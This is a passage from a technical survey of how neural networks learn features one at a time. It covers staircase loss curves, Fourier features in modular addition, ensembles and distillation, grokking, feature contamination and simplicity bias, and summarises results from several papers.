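Neuron 1 reaches the threshold first, at time 6.9/2.5 = 2.8. The best fit using x_1 alone is 2.5x_1, which also accounts for part of the second feature because the inputs are correlated. The residual's correlation with x_2 therefore drops from 2 to 2 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. By then, neuron 2 has accumulated 5.5 of the 6.9 it needs, and it accumulates the rest at the slower rate. Neuron 2 would have become active at time 3.5 if neuron 1 had not changed the residual, and at time 12 if neuron 2 had lost its progress at the first jump.

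When the inputs are uncorrelated, a feature's growth rate equals its strength, so a feature half as strong takes twice as long to appear and reduces the loss a quarter as much.

Networks of this kind, in which each neuron has its own input, are called diagonal linear networks. Pesme and Flammarion had already derived the exact limit of gradient flow for them as the initial weights shrink to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that their own algorithm produces the same sequence of jumps in that limit. For linear networks in which every neuron receives every input, they conjecture a matching result and support it with simulations. These networks learn their features one at a time, and each feature is a pair of input and output directions. Kunin and colleagues leave a general proof open and note that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise.

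### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers often use modular addition as a test case because they can decipher how trained networks solve it. The neurons represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, called Fourier features, and add two numbers by adding the phases of their waves.

Kunin and colleagues use the algorithm to predict the order in which these frequencies appear. They encode the number 0 as a list x of p real numbers, and the number a as x shifted cyclically by a places. Any such list is a sum of waves, and the Fourier coefficient x̂[k] measures how much of frequency k it contains. The network receives the encodings of two numbers and must output the encoding of their sum modulo p. Each neuron takes one inner product with each encoding, adds the two and squares the result, so κ = 3.

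A dormant neuron's utility has local maxima only where all its weights follow a wave of the frequency with the largest coefficient. So from almost every starting point, a neuron whose direction has time to settle will specialise on the strongest frequency the network has not yet learned. The maximum utility is proportional to |x̂[k]|³, so a lower bound on the waiting time is proportional to 1/|x̂[k]|³ and increases eightfold when the coefficient is halved.

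In the experiment, p was 20 and x contained three frequencies with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order. According to the theory, the loss starts at 6.56 and drops to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The 18 neurons formed three groups, one for each frequency. A group needs several neurons, and six are enough, because squaring also produces unwanted terms that cancel only if the neurons' waves have different phases. To handle these groups, the analysis assumes that all the neurons in a group become active together, whereas the algorithm activates them one at a time.

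*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in a more general task, where the network combines a sequence of elements under a group operation such as modular addition. The network learns the more important Fourier features first.

### When the initial weights decide the order

The usual encoding of a number is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the corresponding place. All its Fourier coefficients have the same size, so strength cannot determine which frequencies are learned first. The two thresholds above indicate that the order depends on the neurons' random initial weights. With κ = 2, a neuron that starts at length 0.002 instead of 0.001 needs an accumulated utility of 6.2 instead of 6.9, about 10% less. With κ = 3, it needs 499 instead of 999, about half as much. Random differences between the initial weights therefore affect the timing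 much more at higher degrees.

*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) gives an exact description of this for one class of networks. Each neuron multiplies three or more factors, each with its own weight vector, and the target is a sum of perpendicular features of the same form. The paper defines an activation clock for each neuron and feature, which is the time at which the neuron would grow to ordinary size along that feature if nothing else were present. This time depends on the neuron's random initial weights and is inversely proportional to the feature's strength.

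They prove that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow goes through these clocks in increasing order. When a clock runs out, the neuron learns the feature, unless the neuron has already learned another feature or another neuron has already learned this one. Here is a made-up example:

| | Feature 1 (strength 2) | Feature 2 (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.8 |

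At time 0.5, neuron A learns feature 2, although feature 2 is weaker than feature 1. Neuron A would have learned feature 1 at 0.6, but it is no longer available. Neuron B would have learned feature 2 at 0.8, but that feature is no longer in the residual, so neuron B learns feature 1 at 0.9 instead. A stronger feature is more likely to be learned early, but this is not certain, and a network with too few neurons can fail to learn the strongest features.

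The network learns every feature if it has at least as many neurons as features. Each learned feature disappears from the residual, so ten neurons are enough to learn ten features, whereas the correlation loss requires about 46.

Modular addition fits this theory exactly if the weights are complex numbers, because each frequency is then a single feature. With many frequencies, the steps of the staircase merge into one steep drop after a long flat stretch. For 128 frequencies, 128 neurons and initial weights of scale 0.005, Yarotsky and colleagues' formula predicts that the loss falls from 80% to 20% of its initial value between times 11.2 and 14.2. Their simulation followed the predicted curve closely.

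With real weights, each frequency and its mirror image form a two-dimensional block, and fitting a block exactly takes three neurons. In a simulation of addition modulo 5, the loss fell by about 10%, 20% and 10% of its initial value as the first, second and third neurons joined a block, and the drops for different blocks alternated. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general.

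*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with real weights, in which 1,024 neurons were trained on addition modulo 15. Here too, each neuron kept a single frequency and its mirror image. The seven possible pairs occurred about equally often.

### Staircases in other architectures

Feature strength and initial weights also produce different kinds of staircase in other architectures, according to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026). The paper's theory covers any layer whose output is a sum over interchangeable units, such as neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

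For all these layers, a stationary point of a narrow network is also a stationary point of a wider one if the extra units duplicate existing ones or, in most architectures, have zero weights. Units that are identical or zero also stay that way during training, so a wide network with such units continues to act like a narrower one. Training from small weights can therefore follow saddle-to-saddle learning, moving from a saddle where the network acts as if it had one unit to a saddle where it acts as if it had two, and so on. In ReLU networks, each stage adds a kink to the function the network computes.

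Training can follow this path only if one direction or one unit grows much faster than the rest. In linear networks, the direction of the strongest feature grows fastest. All the units grow along it together, exponentially and at a rate set by the feature's strength. In networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights, a single unit outgrows the others. The simplest model of its growth is dv/dt = v². If two units start at v = 0.001 and v = 0.0008, the second has reached only 0.004 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have reached 0.8.

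Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences of this difference by comparing linear networks with a simplified form of attention that is quadratic in this sense. Giving all features the same strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in the attention network. Adding units hardly affected the linear network but shortened the plateaus in the attention network, because the largest random initial values lie closer together when there are more of them.

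Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with the S-shaped tanh activation probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general. Tanh units are nearly linear when their weights are small, so they first align along one direction. But tanh units of different lengths do not act like one unit, so the network does not move toward the one-unit saddle. Tanh networks can still have plateaus, as Saad and Solla's networks of similar S-shaped units did.

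### The feature ODE

Predicting when each step occurs is hard for ordinary activation functions. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace the network with a much simpler model and check whether its loss curves match the network's. An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and an MLP is a network of fully connected layers, like the networks in this report. The simpler model multiplies the input by a trainable matrix, forms every possible product of the resulting numbers, and takes a trainable weighted sum of these products.

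For a target that is a single Hermite polynomial of degree p in one input direction, the model reduces to two numbers, a and b, that follow gradient flow on

L = ½(1 − c b a^p)².

Here a measures how much the first layer amplifies that direction, and b is the output weight. The constant c is proportional to the p-th power of the input's standard deviation in that direction. Strength in this model therefore comes from the inputs' variances. Learning takes a time of about

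- (1/c) ln(2/(a_0√c)) for degree 1;
- π/(2√2 c a_0) for degree 2,

where a_0 is the initial value of a. If an input varies half as much, a linear target takes roughly twice as long and a quadratic one four times as long.

The equations also reproduce the staircase for targets with a leap of 1, such as z_1 + z_1 z_2. The product z_1 z_2 contributes a term proportional to b a_1 a_2, which grows faster once learning z_1 has made a_1 large.

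Turnbull and colleagues compared these predictions with networks of 8,192 neurons. The predicted and measured learning times agreed closely for linear and most quadratic targets. They left out cubic targets because training on them would have taken too long. On targets like z_1 + z_1 z_2, the networks roughly followed the predicted staircase, but clear steps appeared only when the inputs had very unequal variances. In the two-step example, the first input's variance was about 1,000 times the second's.

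The model contains no individual neurons, so it cannot represent specialisation. It still predicted the staircase for z_1 + z_1 z_2, although the real network's neurons clearly specialised. For some other targets, specialisation made its predictions less accurate. A staircase in the loss is therefore evidence that a network learns features one after another, but not that different neurons learn them.

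### One strong feature in every neuron

In all these examples, a learned feature drops out of the residual, and the weaker features then attract the remaining neurons. Some training objectives have no such residual. *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) analyses one of them.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In the version Wen and Li study, the network receives two altered copies of each training input and is trained to give both the same output. The objective is called non-contrastive because it doesn't require different inputs to have different outputs. A network could satisfy it by giving every input the same output, so they normalise each neuron's output to have a fixed variance.

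Each input is a list of patches. Some patches contain a feature, which is the strong feature v_1 in half of the inputs and the weak feature v_2 in the other half, and the remaining patches contain noise. One copy of the input keeps a random half of the patches, and the other copy keeps the rest. The noise in different patches is independent, so a neuron's responses to the two copies can agree only if it responds to a feature.

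Without further additions, every neuron learns the strong feature. The loss is a sum of separate terms, one per neuron, so the neurons do not interact through it. The neurons use the activation z³, and early in training a feature's pull on a neuron grows with the sixth power of the feature's magnitude. At equal overlap, a feature twice as large therefore pulls 64 times as hard. Wen and Li prove that all the neurons converge to the strong feature, v_1, provided that the number of neurons is much smaller than the ratio of the two features' magnitudes. This outcome also minimises the loss, so better optimisation would not help the neurons learn the weaker feature.

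In practice, engineers avoid this collapse by adding a prediction head, a small trainable layer applied to the output for one of the two copies. In Wen and Li's two-neuron model, the head replaces the second neuron's output f_2 with

F_2 = f_2 + E f_1,

where E is trainable and starts at zero, and it treats the first neuron in the same way. With the head, one neuron learns v_1 and the other learns v_2. Training goes through four stages:

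1. One neuron, say the first, learns the strong feature. The head has hardly changed.
2. E grows, because borrowing the strong feature from f_1 is a faster way to make F_2 match its counterpart than learning it again. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect.
3. The second neuron learns the weak feature, through what they call the acceleration effect.
4. E shrinks back towards zero, and the neurons keep their separate features.

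The third stage depends on the normalisation. Training adjusts F_2 to match the second neuron's output for the other copy, which doesn't pass through the head and is held fixed when computing the gradient. That output contains almost none of the borrowed feature, so the borrowed part of F_2 increases its variance without improving the match. If the second neuron's own weights now grew along v_1, they would add to a part that is already large, and the variance would rise sharply. Growth along v_2 improves the match while raising the variance much less. The head thus creates an interaction between neurons that the loss alone lacks. Once one neuron has learned a feature, learning the same feature in the other reduces the loss less.

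The proof covers two neurons and requires the head to learn more slowly than the rest of the network. On three image datasets, this simple kind of head gave accuracies similar to those of the usual, more complicated heads. Its off-diagonal weights, the counterparts of E, usually rose and then fell, but they returned to near zero in only some runs.

### Several features that are each sufficient

A network trained to classify labelled data can also leave features out, because when several features each identify the class, it can classify correctly after learning just one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, call such data multi-view. For example, a picture of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, any of which would be enough to identify it, but a picture taken from the front may not show the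 wheels.

They illustrate the idea with two classes that have two features each. In 80% of the examples both features of the correct class are present, and in the other 20% one of them is missing. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. As in Cao and colleagues' model, these examples then produce almost no gradient. Too few examples remain for the network to learn the other features, so it memorises the noise in those examples instead. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

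The initial weights largely determine which feature the network learns. Near zero, the activation function in the theorem behaves like z⁴, so a small initial lead grows quickly, even if the leading feature is the weaker one. Even with many neurons per class, which the theorem allows, the network learns only one of the two features for nearly every class.

The full theorem covers many classes with two features each, and a small share μ of the examples lack one of these features. A single network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different initial weights reduces the error to at most 0.001μ, because together the networks have learned all the features. If the two features of a class are equally likely to be learned, the chance that ten networks all miss a given feature is about 0.1%.

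A single network can learn the missing features through distillation, which trains it to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. Suppose a picture of a car has a faint trace of a cat feature because the headlights look a little like eyes. The ensemble has learned both cat features, so it gives the class "cat" a small score. To reproduce that score, the new network has to learn the cat feature it would otherwise have missed. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that distillation also reduces the error to 0.001μ. In self-distillation, a trained network learns to reproduce the outputs of just one other network trained in the same way. Between them, the two have learned about three quarters of the features, and the error falls to at most 0.26μ.

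### Experiments with ensembles

The table shows some of Allen-Zhu and Li's results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The first two rows give results for ordinary convolutional networks. The third is for the linear approximation of such a network, which behaves as the network would under lazy training.

| Network | Single network | Average of ten | Ten trained jointly as one | Distilled from the ten | Self-distilled |
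|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-10-4, linear approximation | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

For the ordinary networks, averaging ten separately trained copies adds about five points, while training ten copies jointly is worse than training one. This fits the theory, because under joint training all ten share one loss, which approaches zero once the combined network has learned enough features to fit the data. In the linear approximation, joint training gives the best result and distillation does not help. Each network's features are fixed there, so ten networks provide more features than one, and a single network cannot acquire the features of the others.

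The accuracy of single networks varied by less than half a point, so the gain from averaging does not come from correcting unlucky runs. Averaging ten distilled ResNet-28-2 networks added only 1.4 points to their individual accuracy, compared with 4.8 points for ordinary ones. This suggests that the distilled networks had learned most, but not all, of the same features.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the images contain redundant features. As input to new networks, they used only a fraction of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. In one case, keeping 8 of 64 channels reduced a single network's accuracy from 79.1% to 76.9%, but an ensemble's only from 82.6% to 82.2%. This evidence is indirect, because the redundancy could come from the trained layer instead of the images.

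Averaging did not help in their experiments with Gaussian inputs and labels generated by another network. For one two-layer network, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.1%. Most of the theory of specialisation uses inputs and labels of this kind, where each feature contributes separately to the label, so no feature can replace another.

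## What specialised features do for generalisation

A network whose neurons point along the right directions needs far fewer examples to learn than a kernel method with fixed features. But it may still predict poorly once the inputs change. A neuron can pick up irrelevant features while it learns a useful one, and training can leave out features that would have helped on new data.

### Why fixed features need more examples

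A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one for each training example, and training sets only the weights. Suppose each input consists of d random signs and the label is the product of two of them, which is a form of the XOR task. With d = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs. A kernel that treats all input directions alike favours no pair, and the products of different pairs are uncorrelated. Averaged over the pairs, n functions can therefore reproduce at most n/499,500 of the label's variance, so the method needs on the order of d² examples.

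A network can instead turn its weight vectors towards the two relevant inputs, and then it only has to learn a function of two variables. Finding those inputs takes about d examples. The relevant part of a random neuron's weight vector is about 1/√d of its length, and the useful part of its gradient is of similar size. Averaging the gradient over n examples leaves noise of about 1/√n in each direction, so the useful part is clearly larger than the noise once n is well above d.

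Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that a ReLU network learns the label −x_1x_2 from about d examples, up to a power of log d, when ordinary SGD trains both layers at the same time on fresh batches. Here d is the input dimension. The kernel that describes lazy training needs about d² examples. Earlier proofs with about d examples had changed the network or the algorithm, or assumed that the algorithm knew which coordinates to use. No method that treats all input directions alike can learn this label from substantially fewer than d examples.

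In the first phase, which Glasgow calls signal-finding, the network's output is close to zero and many neurons evolve almost independently. Each input consists of z, its two relevant entries, and ξ, the rest. The inputs ξ + z and ξ − z have the same label, because reversing both relevant signs leaves their product unchanged. If a neuron is active on both inputs or on neither, their effects on its two relevant weights cancel. The effects add up only if the neuron is active on one input and inactive on the other, which requires |w · z| to exceed |w · ξ|.

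This happens more often as the neuron's relevant weights grow. Let w_sig be the neuron's component along the diagonal whose two clusters have the label that matches the sign of its output weight. Near the start,

dw_sig/dt ≈ 0.40 w_sig,

and the component along the other diagonal shrinks at the same relative rate. With 10,000 inputs, w_sig starts at about a hundredth of the neuron's length and needs roughly 12 units of time to become comparable to it.

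By the end of the first phase, for each of the four clusters, at least a tenth of all neurons point mainly towards it. These neurons dominate the output in the second, signal-heavy phase because their output weights and weight vectors enlarge each other, so they outgrow the unspecialised neurons. The gradient is largest for the cluster that the network fits worst, which evens out the four groups. With fixed output weights, neurons would grow linearly instead of exponentially, and the proof could not rule out that the unspecialised ones keep up. The theorem's bound on the final loss is weak, since it falls only as a power of 1/log d.

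Reusing examples can further reduce the number needed. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that for a single quadratic feature, full-batch gradient descent needs fewer examples than online SGD, which requires roughly d log d.

### Other input distributions

Glasgow's theorem assumes that the inputs are independent random signs. Until recently, every proof that learned features beat fixed ones assumed a particular input distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) gives the first proof that holds for every input distribution. Each input consists of m blocks of m² bits, and each block has its own rule requiring some of its bits to have certain values. The label is positive if the input meets at least one rule.

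Each neuron in Barzilai's network receives a single block. One large gradient step changes the hidden layer, and SGD then trains the output layer. After the step, a small share of the neurons count the bits in their block whose values appear in none of a handful of positive training examples. A high count suggests that the input breaks the rule, and the output layer combines these counts.

The training time is at most exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Any fixed set of features that can represent these labels must contain at least 2^(cm) features for some constant c. Ignoring constants but including the logarithms, the first bound is smaller than the second only when m is in the tens of millions or above. The theorem therefore shows that an advantage is possible in principle, but does not measure it on problems of practical size. The division into blocks also gives the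 network useful information about the task.

Feature learning can also fail to help. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) analyse a single gradient step on a linear target, then apply ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to the network's updated features. The resulting predictions equal those of ridge regression on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. If the inputs have no preferred direction, they never beat the predictions of a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

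Specialised features do help when the inputs vary strongly along a direction that also predicts the target. For example, their theorem guarantees an improvement when there are a fifth as many examples as dimensions, the variance along that direction is 11 times the variance along the others, and the signal-to-noise ratio along it is between 0.13 and 0.48. In the XOR task, specialised features help without such a direction, because the target is quadratic and fixed features suit it badly.

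### Clusters with different features

Each of these tasks has a single rule for its whole dataset. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan and colleagues study data in which the relevant direction differs between clusters of inputs.

In the main experiment, the inputs have 60 entries and come from 25 clusters. The first 25 entries identify the cluster, since entry c averages 1 in cluster c and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The next 25 entries are standard Gaussian, and in cluster c the label depends only on the c-th of them, through a nonlinear function such as a sine or a cubic Hermite polynomial. The last ten entries are irrelevant. The networks have 4,096 neurons and are trained on 500,000 examples, with no separate label giving each example's cluster.

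To predict well, a network has to recognise the cluster and use the right direction. Let μ_c be the mean of cluster c and v_c its relevant direction. A neuron's specialisation score is the share of its length that lies in the plane of one cluster's μ_c and v_c:

S = max over c of √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / |w|.

A neuron counts as specialised if S is at least 0.9, which puts it within 26 degrees of the plane. The monosemanticity score measures how selectively a specialised neuron responds, as the share of its squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 0.04.

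The table covers only active neurons, the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the sum of |a_i||w_i| or its equivalent. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated activations, which pass one of two inner products through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other.

| Activation | Active neurons | Share specialised | Mean monosemanticity score of specialised neurons | Share of specialised neurons scoring above ½ | Test error |
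|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 66% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 46% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 96% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 72% | 0.005 |

Chance cannot explain these shares, because practically no neuron passed the threshold when Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated the weights within the cluster-identifying entries and within the predictive entries. The GELU network has the largest share of specialised neurons, but it has only about 335 of them, compared with about 610 in the ReLU network, because far more ReLU neurons are active. The GELU network also does not have the lowest test error, so a larger specialised share does not always mean better generalisation.

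A specialised neuron can still respond to many clusters. If its weight vector points exactly along v_c, its specialisation score is 1, but its monosemanticity score is only 0.04 because inputs from all clusters vary equally along v_c. It also needs some weight along μ_c to distinguish its own cluster from the others. In slightly more than half of the specialised GELU neurons, most of the activation came from other clusters.

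The result does not depend on perpendicular features. In a second experiment with 50 clusters, neither the cluster means nor the relevant directions were perpendicular. About 22% of active ReLU neurons specialised, and nearly all of those responded mainly to their own cluster. With GELU, 75% of active neurons specialised, and 65% of those responded mainly to their own cluster.

### Networks against Recursive Feature Machines

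A fixed kernel is a weak baseline here because it learns no features. A Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that does learn features, is a fairer comparison. It fits a predictor, measures which input directions change the prediction most on average, stretches the inputs along those directions and fits again. But it stretches all inputs the same way, whichever cluster they belong to.

With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine performed about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed kernel. As the number of clusters rose to 10 and 50, its advantage over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks kept their advantage. Using a separate Recursive Feature Machine for each true cluster worked even better, and with enough data the networks came close to its performance without being given the clusters.

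Another test shows that the networks had recovered the clusters. The researchers grouped inputs by how much each neuron contributed to the output, then fitted a Recursive Feature Machine to each group. These predictors performed almost as well as those fitted to the true clusters, although the grouping procedure had to be given the number of clusters.

A theorem shows why stretching all inputs alike is inadequate. It concerns K clusters, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others, where the target is the same bounded, non-constant function of that direction in every cluster. Averaged over the clusters, all K directions matter equally, so the Recursive Feature Machine stretches them equally, which does not distinguish them. The degree-q part of the target lies in a space with about K^q dimensions, too many for n examples to cover if n grows more slowly than K^q. Because a bounded,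 non-constant function has parts of arbitrarily high degree, no number of examples that grows as a fixed power of K is enough to learn the whole target, and the error stays above a positive constant. This holds even if the method is given the exact average importance of every direction.

A two-layer ReLU network with specialised neurons can reach an error that tends to zero with about K⁷ examples, where K is the number of clusters. The advantage is that the number of examples needed grows polynomially with K rather than super-polynomially. For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about six billion, far more than the 500,000 examples in the experiment, so the bound is probably very loose.

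More importantly, the theorem concerns the network that fits the training data best under a limit on the size of its weights, and it does not prove that gradient descent finds that network. The separate proof that neurons specialise covers only early training from small weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Kawata and colleagues, who showed that a plain network fails to detect the clusters in a different task within a polynomial budget. The same budget is enough for a mixture of experts, which has separate subnetworks and a module that chooses between them. Whether a plain network finds the clusters efficiently must therefore depend on details of the task and the training.

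### Grokking and the number of examples

The number of training examples also matters for grokking, the delayed generalisation that Xu and colleagues found in the XOR task. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) explains this for two-layer networks that learn modular addition and similar tasks, and divides training into three stages.

In the first, lazy stage of training, the output layer fits the training labels using the random responses of the hidden neurons, whose weights hardly change. Without weight decay, the hidden layer would receive almost no gradient once the fit is good. Weight decay keeps the output layer from fitting the labels exactly, and the small remaining error produces a gradient that carries information about the labels. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, a network with 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of all pairs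 of numbers eventually generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002, but not without weight decay. In Saad and Solla's online setting, by contrast, weight decay never helped and could prevent specialisation.

In the second stage, each neuron learns independently of the others. It increases an energy function,

E(w) = ½ |Ỹᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and Ỹ contains the labels, one column per possible answer, with each column's mean subtracted. The energy is high if the neuron's responses correlate strongly with some of the answers. For modular addition with the activation z² and all pairs in the training set, Tian proves that every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency, so neurons again specialise on one frequency each.

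The neurons begin to interact in the third stage. Those with similar responses repel one another, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy has maxima only at those it has not yet learned. This is the same residual effect as before, reached from a different starting point.

Whether the features generalise depends on which maxima exist. For numbers modulo M there are M² possible pairs, and Tian proves that about M log M randomly chosen pairs are enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima, so the required share of pairs falls as log M/M. For M = 127, M log M is 615, or 3.8% of the pairs, ignoring the unknown constant in the bound. In experiments on modular addition and several other group operations, the boundary between memorising and generalising moved with M roughly as predicted.

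With less varied data, other maxima appear at which neurons memorise the training pairs. Tian proves that these are the only maxima when all training pairs have the same answer. With the activation z², a neuron then memorises the single most frequent pair, while ReLU neurons spread their weight over many pairs. In less extreme cases, both kinds of maximum can exist at once, and the learning rate influences which one the network reaches. For M = 127 and 20% of the pairs, the Adam optimiser found generalising features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it found memorising features, which had higher energy, so a neuron can correlate better with the training labels and still do worse on new data.

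Tian's account also predicts that starting the output weights at zero will give the hidden layer a useful gradient sooner. In experiments this sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data. The account further predicts that Muon, an optimiser that strengthens rarely used update directions, will spread neurons over more features, and Muon did help in experiments with few neurons.

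The proofs cover each stage separately, using approximations that held to within about 8% in the modulo-71 experiment. They do not cover a single network's training from random weights to the end.

### Background features that enter a neuron

All the results so far are for networks tested on the kind of data they trained on. In practice the inputs may change, for example from photographs to drawings. Researchers often blame the resulting errors on spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a ReLU network can fail even if the irrelevant features in its inputs never correlated with the label.

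In their model, each input is a sum of perpendicular features. Core features point in opposite directions for the two classes and are enough to classify every input. Background features have random strengths that are independent of the label, positive in training and negative in the changed data.

At first a neuron may respond to both classes. As it learns the core features, it becomes active on almost every example of one class and almost none of the other. The gradient adds the examples of the neuron's own class on which it is active and subtracts those of the other class. In a linear network both classes contribute, so the background features cancel. A specialised ReLU neuron gets almost no contribution from the other class, so the background features of its own class accumulate in its weights instead of cancelling.

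Suppose core features contribute 0.6 to a neuron's input and background features contribute 0.5, so the neuron's response is 1.1. If the background features change sign, the response falls to 0.1. A slightly larger shift reduces the response to zero, and the network can no longer use the core features either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error tends to zero on the original data but stays large on the changed data, even with weight decay. The corresponding linear network learns almost no background features.

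The selectivity that lets ReLU neurons solve XOR therefore also makes them pick up irrelevant features. These features accumulate only if their average is non-zero. With mean-zero Gaussian inputs, which most of the theory of specialisation assumes, their contributions would average out even if only one class activated the neuron.

In the experiments with large networks, Zhang and colleagues started from CLIP, an image model that is robust to changed inputs. They trained students with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce CLIP's internal representations on ordinary training images. They then fitted linear classifiers to CLIP and the students and compared them on eight datasets with changed inputs. The students matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, but on the five datasets based on ImageNet they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between standard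 models and CLIP. They did even worse on two of the other three.

Spurious correlations in CLIP's representations cannot easily explain this gap, because they should affect CLIP and its students alike. But the experiment does not establish feature contamination as the cause, since the students learned to match CLIP only on the training images, and many functions that agree on those images differ on others. The students' neurons provide more direct evidence. After training, they responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to most, as the theory requires, and they were less selective on changed inputs.

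Another test trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with added red pixels that were unrelated to the label. Visualisations of its learned features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. This supports the theory in a deep network, but it does not show how much the added pixels reduce accuracy.

In the model, restricting the updates to the span of the core features would prevent contamination, but nobody knows that span in real data. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that pre-training on diverse data makes background features enter the representation linearly, without removing them.

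### Simplicity bias

A network can also do badly on changed data because it learned too few features. Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on a few simple features when others are available. Earlier proofs of this bias required linearly separable classes or one-dimensional inputs. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, remove these restrictions for early training.

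They use gradient flow from small weights and a slightly smoothed ReLU. While the output is small, each neuron's growth depends on its direction v through

G(v) = (1/2n) Σ_i y_i ReLU(v · x_i).

Neurons pointing in the directions where |G| is largest grow fastest, and growth is exponential, so they come to dominate the output. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the number of neurons. Therefore, until its weights reach ordinary size, a network with thousands of neurons acts like a small one with one neuron per direction. Extra neurons only make it more likely that the network finds all of them.

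Data with an XOR pattern has four such directions, one towards each cluster. The chance of missing any of them is roughly 4 × (3/4)^m for m neurons, or about 1.3% for 20 neurons. Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that in the limit of infinite training time, the network keeps only these four features. The proof assumes that the equivalent four-neuron network converges to them, which they checked in simulations. A network with 4,096 ReLU neurons behaved as predicted, even when the angle between the cluster directions was 60 degrees instead of 90.

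Their test on images places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, all photographs of a class appear with the same digit, so the digit alone identifies the class. In the test set, the pairing is random. They trained a ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, from reduced initial weights, then fitted a linear classifier to its final features to see whether those features still identified the photographs' classes.

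Accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Accuracy on the digits was about 99% with the same features. With light regularisation of the classifier, accuracy on the photographs fell by another eight points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. Long training had therefore weakened the other features without removing them. Stopping earlier might leave a network that is easier to adapt to a new task.

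Simplicity bias and feature contamination can occur together. Simplicity bias leaves features out by limiting the number of directions the neurons learn, and contamination adds useless features to those directions. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the direction that maximises G for one class would mix the core features with the average background.

### From small models to large networks

Real data provide some support for the theory, but mostly for its indirect consequences. The table lists the main predictions about generalisation, including two from earlier work by Chizat and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li.

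| Prediction | Evidence from experiments | Main assumptions of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features need fewer examples than fixed ones | On CIFAR-10, ordinary training beat lazy training by 28 points (Chizat and colleagues) | Random-sign inputs and an XOR target (Glasgow) |
| Neurons specialise on separate clusters | Synthetic data only | Perpendicular features, a cubic target and small initial weights (*Revenge of Monosemanticity*) |
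| About M log M examples preserve features that generalise | Modular addition and other group operations | The activation z² and neurons that learn independently (Tian) |
| Neurons absorb background features | CLIP students and altered CIFAR-10 images | Perpendicular features and fixed output weights (Zhang and colleagues) |
| A few simple features crowd out the rest | ResNet-18 on paired images | Gradient flow from small weights (Tsoy and Konstantinov) |
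| Separate networks miss different features | Averaging ten networks added about five points on CIFAR-100 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Each class has several sufficient features |

The image experiments measure accuracy, the selectivity of neurons or the appearance of learned features. They cannot measure overlaps with the true features, because these are unknown for photographs. Each result could therefore have other causes, such as the slow optimisation that accounts for part of the 28 points.

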